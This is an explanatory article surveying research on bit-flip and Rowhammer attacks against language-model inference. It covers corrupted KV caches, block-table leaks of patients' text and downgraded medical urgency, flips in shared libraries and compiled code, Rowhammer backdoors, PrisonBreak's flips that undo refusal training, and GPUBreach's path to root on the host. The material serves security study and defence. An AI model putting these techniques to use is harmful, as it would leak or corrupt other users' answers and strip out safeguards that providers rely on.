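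A second experiment tested whether the damage spreads to users with a different system prompt. In each of 120 trials, two groups of requests used different prompts, and Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped a bit in one group's cached blocks. Depending on the bit, the flip changed between 28% and 90% of that group's answers, but none of the other group's. A provider that monitors the average quality of all its answers might therefore miss a flip that affects only one customer's chatbot.

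In the last experiment, Yamamoto and Matsuura measured how long the effect lasts. They flipped one bit, then sent 100 requests one after another. They repeated this 30 times for each of four bit positions on both Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for a total of 24,000 requests after a flip. Flipping the top mantissa bit changed 52% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 47% of DeepSeek's. Flipping the top exponent bit changed 91% and 100%, respectively.

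After correction for the number of tests, the proportion of changed answers did not decline significantly over the 100 requests. It trended slightly downward in seven of the eight combinations of model and bit, and in the eighth every answer changed. The trend may reflect the order of the questions, since nothing in vLLM would gradually repair the bit. vLLM also never evicted the damaged block during these runs, but this is weak evidence about a busy service, where other customers' texts compete for the same space, because the test machine had 128 gigabytes of memory and little else to store.

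Yamamoto and Matsuura concluded that the damage grows in proportion to the number of requests while the block stays in the cache. They counted every changed answer as damage, including the one about oxygen.

### Changed answers and wrong answers

Earlier work gave some reason to think that most changes do little harm. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, a random flip in the unshared cache lowered the ARC score by 0.23 percentage points in one model and 0.78 in another, smaller drops than flips in the weights caused.

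*From Token Changes to Task Failures*, the November study, measures harm directly. Yamamoto and Matsuura first selected questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly without a flip. They then flipped either the top mantissa bit or the sign bit at 30 random places in the cached system prompt and marked the new answers. They define two rates:

- T is the probability that a correct answer changes at all.
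- h is the probability that a correct answer becomes wrong.

Every answer that becomes wrong has also changed, so the ratio h/T is the proportion of changes that do harm. If a flip changes 100 correct answers and 6 of them become wrong, h/T is 0.06.

They tested three kinds of question with a known right answer. MBPP+ has short Python programming problems, and a program counts as correct if it passes all the tests. MMLU-Pro has difficult multiple-choice questions that the model reasons through before choosing a letter. TriviaQA has questions whose answer is a short fact. The TriviaQA figures below come from held-out questions, which they had not used when forming their hypotheses. These are the results for the top mantissa bit, per 10,000 answers that were correct before the flip.

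| Task | Changed (T) | Became wrong (h) | h/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 1,300 | 29 | 0.023 |
| MMLU-Pro | 6,400 | 380 | 0.060 |
| TriviaQA, held-out | 53 | 31 | 0.59 |

The sign bit gave nearly the same ratios, at 0.019, 0.062 and 0.60.

The risk can be low even when a high proportion of changes are harmful. More than half of the changes on TriviaQA were harmful, but so few answers changed that a flip spoiled only about one correct answer in 320. On MMLU-Pro, a flip spoiled one in 26, although 94% of the changes were harmless. The length of the answers probably explains much of this difference. In a trivia answer of a few words, the model makes few close choices between tokens, but a change is likely to alter the fact itself. A long chain of reasoning involves many close choices, most of which affect only the wording.

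The ratios are also less exact than they look. All the harm on MBPP+ occurred on four problems, and the 95% interval for its ratio runs from 0 to 0.062. On TriviaQA, automatic marking counted "Tamar River" as wrong because the expected answer was "Tamar". When Yamamoto and Matsuura read the answers themselves, the ratio fell from 0.59 to 0.47. On MMLU-Pro, 303 of the 659 harmful results never reached the closing tag required by the prompt. A provider could detect those with a simple format check, so only about half the harm on that test would be hard to notice.

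Harm also depended on whether the model processed the user's text before or after the flip. If the text arrives afterwards, as in a new conversation, the model uses the damaged prompt to compute the text's keys and values, so the error spreads to them. If the text is already cached, as it may be later in a conversation, the error can reach only its last few tokens and the newly generated ones. On the held-out trivia questions, the harm rate was 3.1 per thousand in new conversations and 1.6 per thousand when the text was already cached. On MMLU-Pro, the difference was too small to establish. The figures in the table are for new conversations.

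### A rule against medical advice

A system prompt often contains rules as well as format instructions, and a flip might weaken the rules. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* used a prompt that assigned the model the role of support assistant for a small software company and prohibited medical advice. Yamamoto and Matsuura wrote 100 borderline medical requests, such as questions about a symptom, and used the 89 that the model refused because of this rule.

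Flipping the top mantissa bit changed 17% of the refusals. In 12 of 2,670 cases, the model refused as required and then made a medical claim. These claims linked a stiff neck to a pillow or sleeping position, or redness to a possible infection that needs treatment.

Eleven of the 30 flips caused at least one such lapse, but all 12 lapses came from the same two requests. The other 87 refusals held under every flip of that bit. The claims were mild, and one author checked them by hand. The result shows that a flip can undo a refusal that was already close to failing. It is not evidence that a random flip can disable a rule. Yamamoto and Matsuura did not test more dangerous subjects.

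### Harm falls on questions the model already finds hard

To find out which questions were at risk, Yamamoto and Matsuura had the undamaged model answer each question 16 times with some randomness. They called a question "fragile" if at least one of the 16 answers was wrong. Fragile questions made up 11% of the held-out trivia set and accounted for all 204 cases of harm from top mantissa flips. They made up half of MMLU-Pro and accounted for 627 of 659 cases. In MMLU-Pro, a flip made 7.3% of correct answers to fragile questions wrong, compared with 0.37% of correct answers to the other questions.

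They had predicted this pattern before running the held-out tests, which makes it more convincing than one noticed afterwards. It also makes sense, because a model that reliably answers a question correctly will usually reach the same answer despite different wording near the start, while a small change can lead to a wrong answer when the model is right only three times in four.

The best predictor of whether an answer changed was how close the two most likely tokens came to a tie at some point in the answer, whether or not the model knew the subject. MBPP+ answers changed often because there are many ways to write the same working program.

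This is a rather poor result for an attacker. Of the single flips at 30 random places, the worst spoiled 5.8% of correct answers. Unlike an attacker who changes carefully chosen weights, this attacker could not choose which questions went wrong or what the false answers would be. But a wrong answer to a hard question looks like an ordinary mistake, so the provider would have little reason to suspect a fault. Yamamoto and Matsuura therefore recommend checking the cached blocks with a checksum rather than monitoring the answers.

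### Answers also change without any fault

Even at temperature 0, a language model on a busy server does not always give the same answer to the same question. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to changes in the number of requests that the GPU processes together. When this number changes, the GPU may add the same numbers in a different order. Because it rounds after each step, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). This difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, as a bit flip can.

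Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are correct.

In April, Yamamoto and Matsuura kept the batches the same before and after the flip, so this effect could not change their results. In November they used it as a comparison. They asked each question twice before the flips, once when selecting it and once later, in different batches. The new batches alone changed 11% of the MBPP+ answers and 17% of the refusals, while flips of the top mantissa bit changed 13% and 17%. By the April measure, ordinary traffic on a healthy server would therefore have looked almost as damaging as a bit flip.

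This comparison is strong evidence that T is a poor measure of damage, but weaker evidence about whether flips do more harm than new batches. The new batches made none of the programs or refusals wrong, but they provided only one extra answer per question. If new batches did harm at the same rate as flips, one would expect fewer than one wrong answer among the 226 programming problems, so finding none is little evidence that they do less harm.

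MMLU-Pro allows a better comparison, because reshuffled batches spoiled 1.5% of the answers there, or about nine of 605, while flips spoiled 3.8%. A flip was about two and a half times as likely to spoil an answer as a reshuffled batch, though this estimate is rough because reshuffling spoiled only about nine answers.

Ordinary variation in hardware and batch size can also affect accuracy. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same models in BF16 on 12 set-ups that differed in the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. For one reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy across set-ups was about 9 percentage points on a mathematics competition and about 1 point on a larger set of mathematics problems. They found that reasoning models were especially sensitive because a small difference early in a long chain of thought can grow.

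The November study counts only correct answers that become wrong. A flip may also turn wrong answers into right ones, particularly on fragile questions, and h excludes these. A service's overall accuracy could therefore fall less than h suggests, perhaps much less. Users who would otherwise have received the right answer are still harmed, but calculating how many additional errors a flip causes requires counting changes in both directions.

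The main conclusion from April holds in a weaker form. A damaged block continues to cause errors for as long as vLLM keeps it, but after N requests that would otherwise all have been answered correctly, the expected number of spoiled answers is h × N rather than T × N. That is about 0.3 rather than 13 for 100 programming problems, and about 4 rather than 64 for 100 MMLU-Pro questions. The rate in a real service would depend on how many of its users' questions are fragile, which neither study measured.

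### How far the results carry

All the harm rates come from one model with 8 billion parameters, one system prompt of fewer than 110 tokens and two bit positions. The DeepSeek model was used only in the April persistence test, which did not check whether the answers were right. Fewer questions may be fragile with larger models, and system prompts in real products are often much longer. A longer prompt has more blocks where a flip could land, but each token may receive less attention, so the harm per flip could be higher or lower.

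The model in both studies always chose its most likely token. Many chatbots add some randomness, so their answers vary from one request to the next even without rounding effects. In such a service, a change in a single answer means little, and it is more useful to measure whether a flip makes wrong answers more frequent.

The April rates are better read as averages over random locations than as an upper limit on severity, which is how Yamamoto and Matsuura described them. They reasoned that their attacker could flip any bit position within a number, but the layer, the token and the number itself were random. These also affect the damage. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flips in the cache of Phi's layer 8 left an ARC score of 82.5%, while flips in the next layer reduced it to 73.3%. An attacker who searched for the most sensitive number in a prompt might do more damage than either study found.

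Both studies flipped the bits in software. Wang and colleagues point out that the April study did not evaluate whether a real memory chip would have a weak cell in the right place, or whether that cell would flip in the required direction. According to *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, researchers have physically flipped the top mantissa bit and the top exponent bit of 16-bit numbers in GPU memory, but not the sign bit. Nobody has yet physically flipped a bit in a long-lived prefix block. The closest attempt, CacheTrap, reached only the short-lived cache of a single request.

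## Bit flips in the serving software

An error in one weight or cached value often has little effect on the model's answer, because each value is one of many in a long sum. A bit flip in the software around the model can have a more direct effect. If it changes an entry in the block table, which determines what memory the GPU reads, the GPU can read the wrong data. If it changes an instruction in a program, the processor can perform the wrong operation. The attacker does not have to find a sensitive weight, and none of the attacks below requires a copy of the model's weights.

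vLLM stores each block number in 32 bits. If an entry holds 812, flipping its lowest bit gives 813, and flipping the fifth-lowest gives 828. On a server with 2,000 blocks, both numbers belong to real blocks, so the GPU reads the wrong one as usual and no error appears. Flipping one of the highest bits gives a number for which no block exists, and the attack fails.

Wang and colleagues go too far in *BlockJack* when they argue that every bit of the table is critical, whereas most weights tolerate errors. In their physical test, the server had 512 blocks, so only flips in the lowest nine of an entry's 32 bits could lead to another block. The table took up 8 kilobytes of the machine's 16 gigabytes of memory, so a flip at a random place would hit it about once in two million tries. It is therefore a good target only for an attacker who can control where a flip lands.

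### How one wrong entry mixes two users' texts

In *BlockJack*, the attacker and the victim send requests to the same model, and vLLM stores their keys and values in different blocks. A bit flip then changes one entry in one person's row of the block table to the number of the other person's block. The weights, prompts and cached values don't change, but for every further token of that answer, the model reads 16 tokens of the wrong person's text. The flip must happen while the model is generating the answer, after it has stored both texts, and the effect ends with the request.

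Sixteen tokens are enough for a diagnosis or a short list of symptoms. The rest of the request, often including the question, stays in its own blocks, so the answer can still sound natural.

If the fault hits the attacker's row, the attacker's answer can reveal what the victim wrote. In one example, a patient with stage 2 lung cancer asked how to treat it, and the attacker asked how to treat flu. Without a fault, the attacker received advice about rest and fluids. When the fault changed one entry, the attacker instead received sympathy about the lung cancer and a discussion of surgery, chemotherapy and radiation. The patient's own answer did not change, so the patient had no sign that anything had leaked.

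Wang and colleagues got such a leak from all seven models they tried, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families. The leak therefore does not depend on one model's design. They chose the prompts themselves and reported only whether each model leaked, so their results don't show how often a leak would happen with ordinary requests.

The result also depended on which block the wrong entry pointed to. When it pointed to the formatting around the patient's text, the model replied only with "I". In another case the model refused to answer. A successful attacker learns a diagnosis but would need other information, such as a list of the clinic's patients, to connect it to a person.

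### Less urgent medical advice

A fault in the victim's row has the opposite effect, letting the attacker's text change the victim's answer. In the main example, a patient reports crushing chest pain, numbness in the left arm and cold sweats, and asks whether to worry. The attacker asks the same question about mild chest pain that seems related to food and stress. Normally the model tells the patient to seek medical attention immediately because of a possible heart attack. After the fault, it mentions acid reflux and muscle strain first and suggests, without urgency, that the patient see a professional for an evaluation.

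To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues built 248 scenarios from 2,000 messages that real patients had sent to an online medical service. The scenarios covered 25 kinds of complaint. In each one, the attacker described the same complaint as the patient but gave it a harmless cause, such as heartburn after a big meal.

Five other language models judged the replies, rating the urgency of the recommended care on four levels and how well the reply fitted the patient's question. Wang and colleagues counted a "covert downgrade" when the altered reply recommended less urgent care than the original and the judge still found it consistent with the question. The table gives the percentage of scenarios with a covert downgrade.

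| Model that answered | Lowest of five judges | Highest of five judges | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.2% | 41.1% | 34.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 29.0% | 38.7% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 37.7% | 31.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 20.2% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.1% | 19.8% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.1% | 26.4% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.2% | 31.9% | 16.0% |

Much of the range from 5.2% to 41.1% comes from differences between judges. For the same replies from Llama-3.2-1B, one judge's figure was 5.2% and another's was 31.9%. The averages vary less but still differ by a factor of two between models. Model size does not explain this difference, since the two Llama models had almost the same average. Depending on the judge, 63% to 96% of the downgrades were by a single level.

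When the attacker described somewhat more serious symptoms, such as chest pain when walking uphill, downgrades of any kind fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. When the attacker instead described a harmless complaint unrelated to the patient's, the number of downgrades barely changed, but the replies fit the patient's question less often, by 11 to 19 points.

Some of the downgrades in that second result may occur only because the model no longer sees the patient's own symptoms, whatever text replaces them. Wang and colleagues did not try neutral text, which would have shown how much the attacker's words add.

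The judges may also have been too lenient about whether a reply fit the patient's message. Before the experiment, they caught 89% to 99% of replies that belonged to a patient with a different complaint, but a mismatch is harder to spot when both patients complain of chest pain. In the main example, the altered reply says that the pain "seems related to food and stress", which the patient never wrote. A real patient might notice that, but no patients or doctors took part in the study.

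Wang and colleagues reproduced both effects in two other serving programs, SGLang and Sonar. Changing one entry was enough in Sonar and in one configuration of SGLang. Another SGLang configuration looks up each token separately, and there they changed eight entries to expose the diagnosis. Changing that many with physical faults would be much harder. The vLLM team confirmed the vulnerability in September 2026. Proposed patches for vLLM and Sonar check each entry against a separate record before using it.

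### Aiming at one person

To target a particular person, an attacker has to know which block holds that person's text. A newly started vLLM server assigns block numbers in ascending order, so an attacker who knows the service's public settings can work out the right one. After the server has handled some requests, the attacker can still predict the block if they have a good estimate of how much of the memory those requests have occupied. Once the server has used every block, the attacker can no longer predict the right one reliably.

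The 512 blocks in Wang and colleagues' physical test held 8,192 tokens, so a few dozen requests of ordinary length could fill them. Data-centre GPUs have room for many more blocks, but a busy service would probably still use them all soon after starting. A service that shuts down when idle and starts a fresh copy for the next request returns to the predictable state each time.

Untargeted attacks could still do harm, since any user's text may be sensitive. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often such attacks would do harm, which depends on how full the cache is and how many cached requests contain anything private or important.

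### The physical test of *BlockJack*

All the *BlockJack* results above come from software fault injection on a block table in GPU memory. Wang and colleagues also caused the fault physically with Rowhammer, but on a much simpler system, a desktop computer with one DDR4 memory module. It ran vLLM and the small Llama-3.2-1B on its CPU, so the block table was in main memory. They did not attempt a physical attack on a table in GPU memory.

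The researchers ran 20 campaigns of up to 90 minutes, ten for each kind of attack. The attacker's answer revealed the victim's text in three of the ten campaigns for one attack, and the attacker's text changed the victim's answer in eight of the ten for the other. They tried 142 times in total to flip a bit in the table. Seventy attempts changed the entry to the intended number, and 60 of those produced an expected marker in the answer. They did not repeat the medical benchmark with physical flips.

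Suitable memory cells were scarce. The researchers saw flips in 326 of the memory areas they tested, but only 24 of those areas had a flip that could change a block number into another useful one. Three of the campaigns aimed at private text ended without finding any.

The researchers also had two advantages that their imagined attacker would not have. They used privileged software to place the table on a weak cell, and they paused vLLM during each attempt because its memory traffic interfered with the attack. In a separate test without the privileged software, the table landed on the intended cell in 36 of 302 tries. Each try took several minutes, and a failed one required a full restart. If the server were still paused and the flip succeeded about half the time, as it did in the campaigns, roughly one try in 17 would change the entry as planned.

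The test shows that a real memory fault in the table can pass through unmodified vLLM and affect a user's answer. It is weaker evidence that an ordinary tenant could do this to a running service.

### One flipped bit in a shared library

Attackers can also flip bits in program code. Programs constantly choose between two paths, for example by jumping to another instruction if two numbers are equal and carrying on if they are not. On common processors, "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by a single bit. Flipping that bit makes the program take the wrong path every time. The program often keeps running because the new instruction is also valid.

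Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe an attack called FrameFlip in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*. It flips one bit in OpenBLAS, a matrix multiplication library that machine-learning frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow can use when a model runs on an ordinary processor. They tested the attack on ten combinations of an image classifier and a dataset. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of picture, one flip reduced the accuracy of three classifiers from between 72% and 76% to zero. Accuracy in the other seven combinations fell to the level of random guessing or below. It can fall below that level because the damaged program makes the same mistake every time, so a model that used to be right can become consistently wrong.

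The same flip in the library's code can damage different models, whereas a weight flip that harms one model may be harmless in another. Li and colleagues tested 116 branches in the library, and flips in at least nine of them destroyed more than 88% of the accuracy in all ten combinations. The attacker therefore needs to know which library the service uses, but not which model it runs.

The operating system keeps one copy of a shared library in memory and gives it to every program that loads the same file. A single flip in that copy can therefore damage several services on one machine, and it persists until the machine reboots. A program with its own built-in copy of the library would not be affected.

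Li and colleagues studied only models that run on CPUs, which limits the attack's relevance to large language models. However, cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic on GPUs, has similar branches. Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover* reports that *GPUBreach* (2026) changed one of these branches and lowered a model's accuracy from 80% to zero, after first using bit flips to gain access to other programs' GPU memory.

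### Models compiled into programs

Some companies turn a trained model into a stand-alone program to make it run faster on a particular processor. The program's machine code sets the order and size of the model's calculations, and the weights are stored alongside it. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined 16 such programs, made from older image models with the compilers TVM and Glow. They flipped the bits of the code one at a time and called a bit vulnerable if flipping it left a classifier running but no better than guessing. For the one image generator, they looked for drastic changes in the pictures.

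About 2% of the code bits were vulnerable, or some 16,600 in an average program. Hong and colleagues estimated that a random flip in the weights of the classifier VGG16 had a 1.3% chance of doing damage, even though they counted much milder damage. A bit of code is thus more likely to be vulnerable than a bit of the weights, but there is far less code. Chen and colleagues tested about 39 kilobytes of code in one compiled classifier, whose weights take up some 94 megabytes. A stray flip that hits either is around 2,400 times as likely to land in the weights as in the code.

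Chen and colleagues then physically attacked nine of the classifiers, five times each, on a machine with DDR4 memory. The attacker knew the structure of each model but not its weights. An average of 1.4 flips reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level expected from random guessing among ten categories. A single flip was enough in 71% of the runs, and none of the programs crashed.

Quantization gave almost no protection because the attack does not change the weights. The quantized classifiers needed 1.4 to 1.6 flips on average. A smaller proportion of the bits in their code was vulnerable, but the code was larger, so each program still had more than 10,000 vulnerable bits.

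Many bit flips make an image classifier favour one category whatever picture it receives, but the attacker has limited control over which category. In one program that read handwritten digits, 7,699 of the vulnerable bits pushed it towards 1 when flipped, and only eight pushed it towards 4.

### Control code for a GPU

Large language models usually run on GPUs, but the main processor still directs the work. PyTorch can compile parts of a model into faster GPU programs while the service is running (just-in-time compilation) and then reuse them. vLLM does this by default. For each request, control code on the main processor decides whether an existing compiled version fits and what work to send to the GPU.

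*JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) attacks these decisions. If the control code wrongly skips some of the GPU's work, the model produces gibberish. If it rejects a usable compiled version, the service produces the same answer much more slowly. Researchers call an attack that wastes computing time like this a sponge attack.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues first tested candidate branches with software fault injection. Of the 20 branches they considered most promising for producing gibberish, five did so in at least one of four language models, and one did so in all four. Of the 20 they considered most promising for slowing responses, ten at least doubled the response time, five of them in all four models. They also tested three random samples of 20 branches and found no vulnerable ones. They conclude that vulnerable branches are sparse, but finding none in 60 random picks is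 compatible with up to about 5% of branches being vulnerable.

They then used Rowhammer on a desktop computer with a GPU and DDR4 memory that lacked error correction. One flip in main memory was enough to cause either effect, and the attack did not involve the GPU's own memory.

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Seconds per request before | Seconds per request after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
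| Qwen3-8B | 8.8 | 2,524 | 0.85 | 105.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 24.1 | 120 million | 0.79 | 76.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56.9 | 411 million | 0.73 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.04 | 14,600 | 1.05 | 107.3 |

The slow answers took 97 to 125 times as long as the normal ones but matched them token for token, so a check of answer quality would find nothing wrong. Users would notice a wait of more than a minute for a 32-token reply, and so would any provider that tracks response times. If the slowdown were the same under full load, the affected copy of the model could serve only about 1% of its usual traffic.

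The experiment used PyTorch 2.9.1 directly, so it did not test a running vLLM service. Other versions of PyTorch may have their vulnerable branches in different places. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also report results for each model but not the number of physical attempts, so the attack's success rate is unknown.

### What each target offers an attacker

The four targets differ most in how far the effects of a bit flip spread. The effects are narrowest for a block-table entry and can be widest for code, because several models on the same machine may use the same code.

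| Target | Whose answers change | What the attacker can choose | What people may notice | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | everyone who uses that copy of the model | with several exact flips, a false answer or a bias on one subject | anything from gibberish to almost nothing | until the provider reloads the model |
| Prefix block | users whose requests share the opening text | very little in the tests so far | mostly readable answers, a few of them wrong | until vLLM discards the block |
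| Block table | one user | 16 tokens of text, and on a fresh server also the victim | a fluent answer that may not quite fit | one request |
| Program code | everyone who uses the damaged code on that machine | the kind of failure, but not the content | gibberish, useless predictions or long delays | for a shared library, until the machine reboots |

An attacker who uses the block table can control one answer precisely but must repeat the work for each new victim. The 60 successes in the physical test took almost 32 hours, or about two an hour, even with privileged software and a paused server. Misleading a thousand patients at that rate would take about three weeks. A flip in shared code affects the next thousand requests without further effort, but the damage is so obvious that the provider would probably restart the machine soon.

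Flipping chosen bits in the weights can have wide reach and still give the attacker fine control. Yan and colleagues, for example, biased a model towards one brand. But their attack required detailed knowledge of the model and 12 exact flips, whereas the table and code attacks usually need only one flip.

The targets also differ in how much evidence an attack leaves. Damaged weights and code stay in memory, and comparing them with the original files would expose the flip. A block-table attack would leave much less evidence. If a patient complained about one strange answer, the provider would find that the weights, code and cached text were all correct, and the false entry would have belonged to a request that had already ended. Asking the same question again would probably produce the right advice.

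## Physical attacks on real memory chips

Most of the results so far come from software fault injection. A physical attacker has to use whichever cells are weak in a particular chip. Researchers first flipped bits in the main memory of ordinary computers, and did not do so in the memory of separate graphics cards until 2025. Most of their attacks were on hardware with ECC switched off or missing. GPUThor, which defeated ECC on four workstation cards in 2026, is an exception.

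### Virtual machines and the first attacks on models

Two teams showed in August 2016 that Rowhammer can break the separation between virtual machines. In *One Bit Flips, One Cloud Flops*, Yuan Xiao and colleagues attacked the hypervisor Xen in a mode that some public clouds used at the time. Bit flips gave their virtual machine access to all of the host's memory. Xiao's team used this access to copy the secret key of a web server in another virtual machine and to get past the password check on a login server.

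Some hypervisors save memory by finding identical data in different virtual machines and keeping a single copy for all of them. In *Flip Feng Shui*, Kaveh Razavi and colleagues exploited this feature on a computer with DDR3 memory. They flipped a bit in a shared copy, which changed a login key in another virtual machine and let them log in to it. Operators can turn the feature off, but an inference service can't easily do without its equivalent, the single shared copy of the weights.

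Both teams attacked keys and the tables that control access to memory, not machine-learning models. One wrong bit in a key or table can be enough for an attack to succeed, whereas a neural network tolerates most errors.

Fan Yao, Adnan Siraj Rakin and Deliang Fan attacked models with 8-bit weights in *DeepHammer* (2020). The attacker and victim were separate programs on a desktop computer with DDR3 memory and no ECC. The attacker had a copy of the model and flipped a series of chosen bits, which reduced 11 kinds of neural network to random guessing within minutes. The series of flips overcame the protection that 8-bit quantization had given against single flips in Hong and colleagues' tests.

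### Backdoors and unwanted flips

Some attackers prefer a model that still seems to work. A classifier with a backdoor classifies inputs normally unless they contain a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture, in which case it outputs the category the attacker chose. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the backdoor. In a shared service, it matters only for inputs the attacker can influence. An attacker could use it to get a forbidden image past a content filter, but could not make the service misclassify a stranger's photos without first adding the trigger to them.

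Xiang Li and colleagues reported in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (USENIX Security 2025) that flipping one bit can be enough to create a backdoor. On average, the trigger worked on 99.6% of inputs, and the models lost only 0.06% of their normal accuracy. The attacker needs a copy of the model and must flip one exact bit in the computer's main memory. The classifiers stored their weights at full 32-bit precision, so flipping a single exponent bit could change a weight greatly.

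*ROBBIN* (2026) argues that Rowhammer backdoors are often unreliable on real hardware because researchers usually choose which bits to flip by studying the model, without considering how the memory chip will behave. Disturbing a row to flip the chosen bit can also flip other weak cells in that row. These extra flips make the trigger fail more often and lower the model's accuracy on normal inputs.

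The number of extra flips depends on the chip. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) reports an average of about 101 flips per 4-kilobyte page for one DDR4 chip and about 14 for another. A page of that size holds 4,096 8-bit weights. Perhaps half of the weak cells hold a value that they can lose at any given time, so an attacker who wanted to change one weight in a page of the first chip might also change about 50 others. A simulation that flips only the chosen bit leaves out this damage. Attacks that need dozens of flips cause more of it, since every page they target adds unwanted flips.

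*ROBBIN* first recorded which bits flipped in the target memory and then designed the backdoor around all of them. It tested the attack on three ordinary DDR4 chips with two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, which sort small pictures into ten categories. The trigger worked close to 90% of the time on all three chips, and accuracy on normal pictures stayed above 83%.

That accuracy is a weakness of the attack, because undamaged models of this kind usually score above 90%, and a provider that regularly ran a standard test might notice the loss. The attacker also has to measure the victim's own memory beforehand, because the pattern of weak cells differs from chip to chip. A cloud customer can measure only the memory that the provider assigns to them.

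### Eight flips in a graphics card

Lin and colleagues worked on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory that some cloud providers also rent out. They assumed that the attacker and victim share the card by time-slicing and that ECC is off.

Graphics memory was harder to attack than main memory. It takes about four times as long to respond and refreshes its cells more often, so a program has less opportunity to disturb a row before the next refresh. Manufacturers also solder the chips to the card, which makes measuring equipment hard to attach. In the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*, team member Gururaj Saileshwar compares the work to "hammering blind". The team saw no sign of progress until the first bit flipped, and nearly gave up.

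The researchers searched four of the card's memory banks and found eight bits that flipped, at least one in each bank and never two in the same row. By their description, the card has between 192 and 384 banks, so they covered one or two percent of its memory. If the rest is similar, about 400 to 800 of the card's roughly 400 billion bits can be flipped. That is one in every 500 million to 1 billion bits, compared with one in 325 in the weaker of the two DDR4 chips. Unwanted flips are therefore much less of a problem on this card, but the attacker has little choice of which bits to change.

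A single bit flip was still enough to ruin an image classifier. The researchers tested five well-known models with FP16 weights, and each lost between 56 and 80 percentage points of accuracy. According to the University of Toronto article, accuracy in the worst case fell from 80% to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among a thousand categories. AlexNet, the oldest of the five, is normally only about 56% accurate, so a 56-point drop would leave its accuracy near zero.

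This attack does not require detailed knowledge of the model, because in networks like these a large share of the weights can do serious damage when their top exponent bit flips. The attacker does need a weak memory cell that happens to store a top exponent bit, which is one of the 16 bits in an FP16 weight, and that fails from 0 to 1. If weak cells are spread evenly and half fail in each direction, about one in 32 is suitable.

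A language model with 8 billion weights in BF16 would fill a third of the card's memory and, by the same estimate, lie over perhaps 130 to 260 weak cells. Four to eight of those could turn a small weight into an enormous one. But an attacker who needs particular bits, such as the 12 that Yan and colleagues flipped to favour a brand of cola, would almost certainly find none of them on a weak cell by chance. The attacker would have to influence where the data goes in memory so that each of those bits lands on a weak cell.

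Lin and colleagues informed NVIDIA on 15 January 2025, and later AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. In July, NVIDIA sent its customers a security notice that recommended ECC.

### Flips that change a language model's behaviour

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. In *PrisonBreak*, Zachary Coalson and colleagues looked for bits in the weights that, when flipped, would undo this training and leave the model's other abilities mostly intact. They needed 5 to 25 flips in each of ten open models. The altered models complied with 80% to 98% of a set of harmful requests, without any special wording in the prompt.

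The researchers also used Rowhammer to physically flip bits in a GPU's GDDR6 memory. Five models then complied with 69% to 91% of the harmful requests. An attack like this requires ECC to be off or bypassed. The lower physical rates are to be expected, because an attacker can't always flip the best bits on a real card.

Someone who only wants forbidden answers has little reason to use this attack, because it requires a copy of the model, and anyone with a copy can train it further to remove its refusals. In a shared service, the attack would harm other people. For example, a chatbot for teenagers could start answering questions that its provider had promised it would refuse, for everyone using that replica.

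*CacheTrap* (2025), by Mohaiminul Al Nahian and colleagues, describes an attack that flips one bit in the KV cache of a running request, without changing the model's weights. The flip acts as a trigger that pushes the model towards an answer the attacker chose in advance, such as a particular category in a classification task. The same cache position works for many different questions, so the attacker doesn't have to know what the user asked. The attacker has far more control than with the random flips in cached prompts that Yamamoto and Matsuura studied.

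The effect also doesn't last nearly as long, because the flip changes a value in one request's own cache rather than in a prefix block. The attacker has to flip the bit while the model is still working on that request, and must repeat the attack for each new victim. The attack leaves the weights and the user's text unchanged, so the provider would find no damage by checking them afterwards.

### From damaged data to control of the machine

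Until 2026, the published attacks on graphics memory could only damage data that happened to lie on a weak cell. GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge instead use bit flips to gain access to someone else's memory.

A GPU keeps a page table for each program, recording which parts of physical memory the program can use, roughly as vLLM's block table does for requests. If a flip makes an entry in the attacker's page table point to the wrong place, the attacker may be able to rewrite the table. The attacker's program could then read and write any of the GPU's memory. Similar attacks on ordinary computers date back about a decade and include Xiao and colleagues' attack on virtual machines.

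In *GPUBreach*, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated this on an RTX A6000 shared by time-slicing, with ECC off. They started with ordinary user rights on the GPU and gained access to all of its memory. They then stole secret keys from another program that was using cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and copied a language model's weights. The same experiments included the change to the cuBLAS library that cut a model's accuracy to zero.

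The attacker then took over the host computer. The GPU's driver runs on the main processor with high privileges and trusts some data that the GPU can write. By corrupting this data, the attacker gained a root shell, which gives full administrator control of the operating system. The attack worked even with an active IOMMU, a hardware feature that limits which parts of main memory a device can access.

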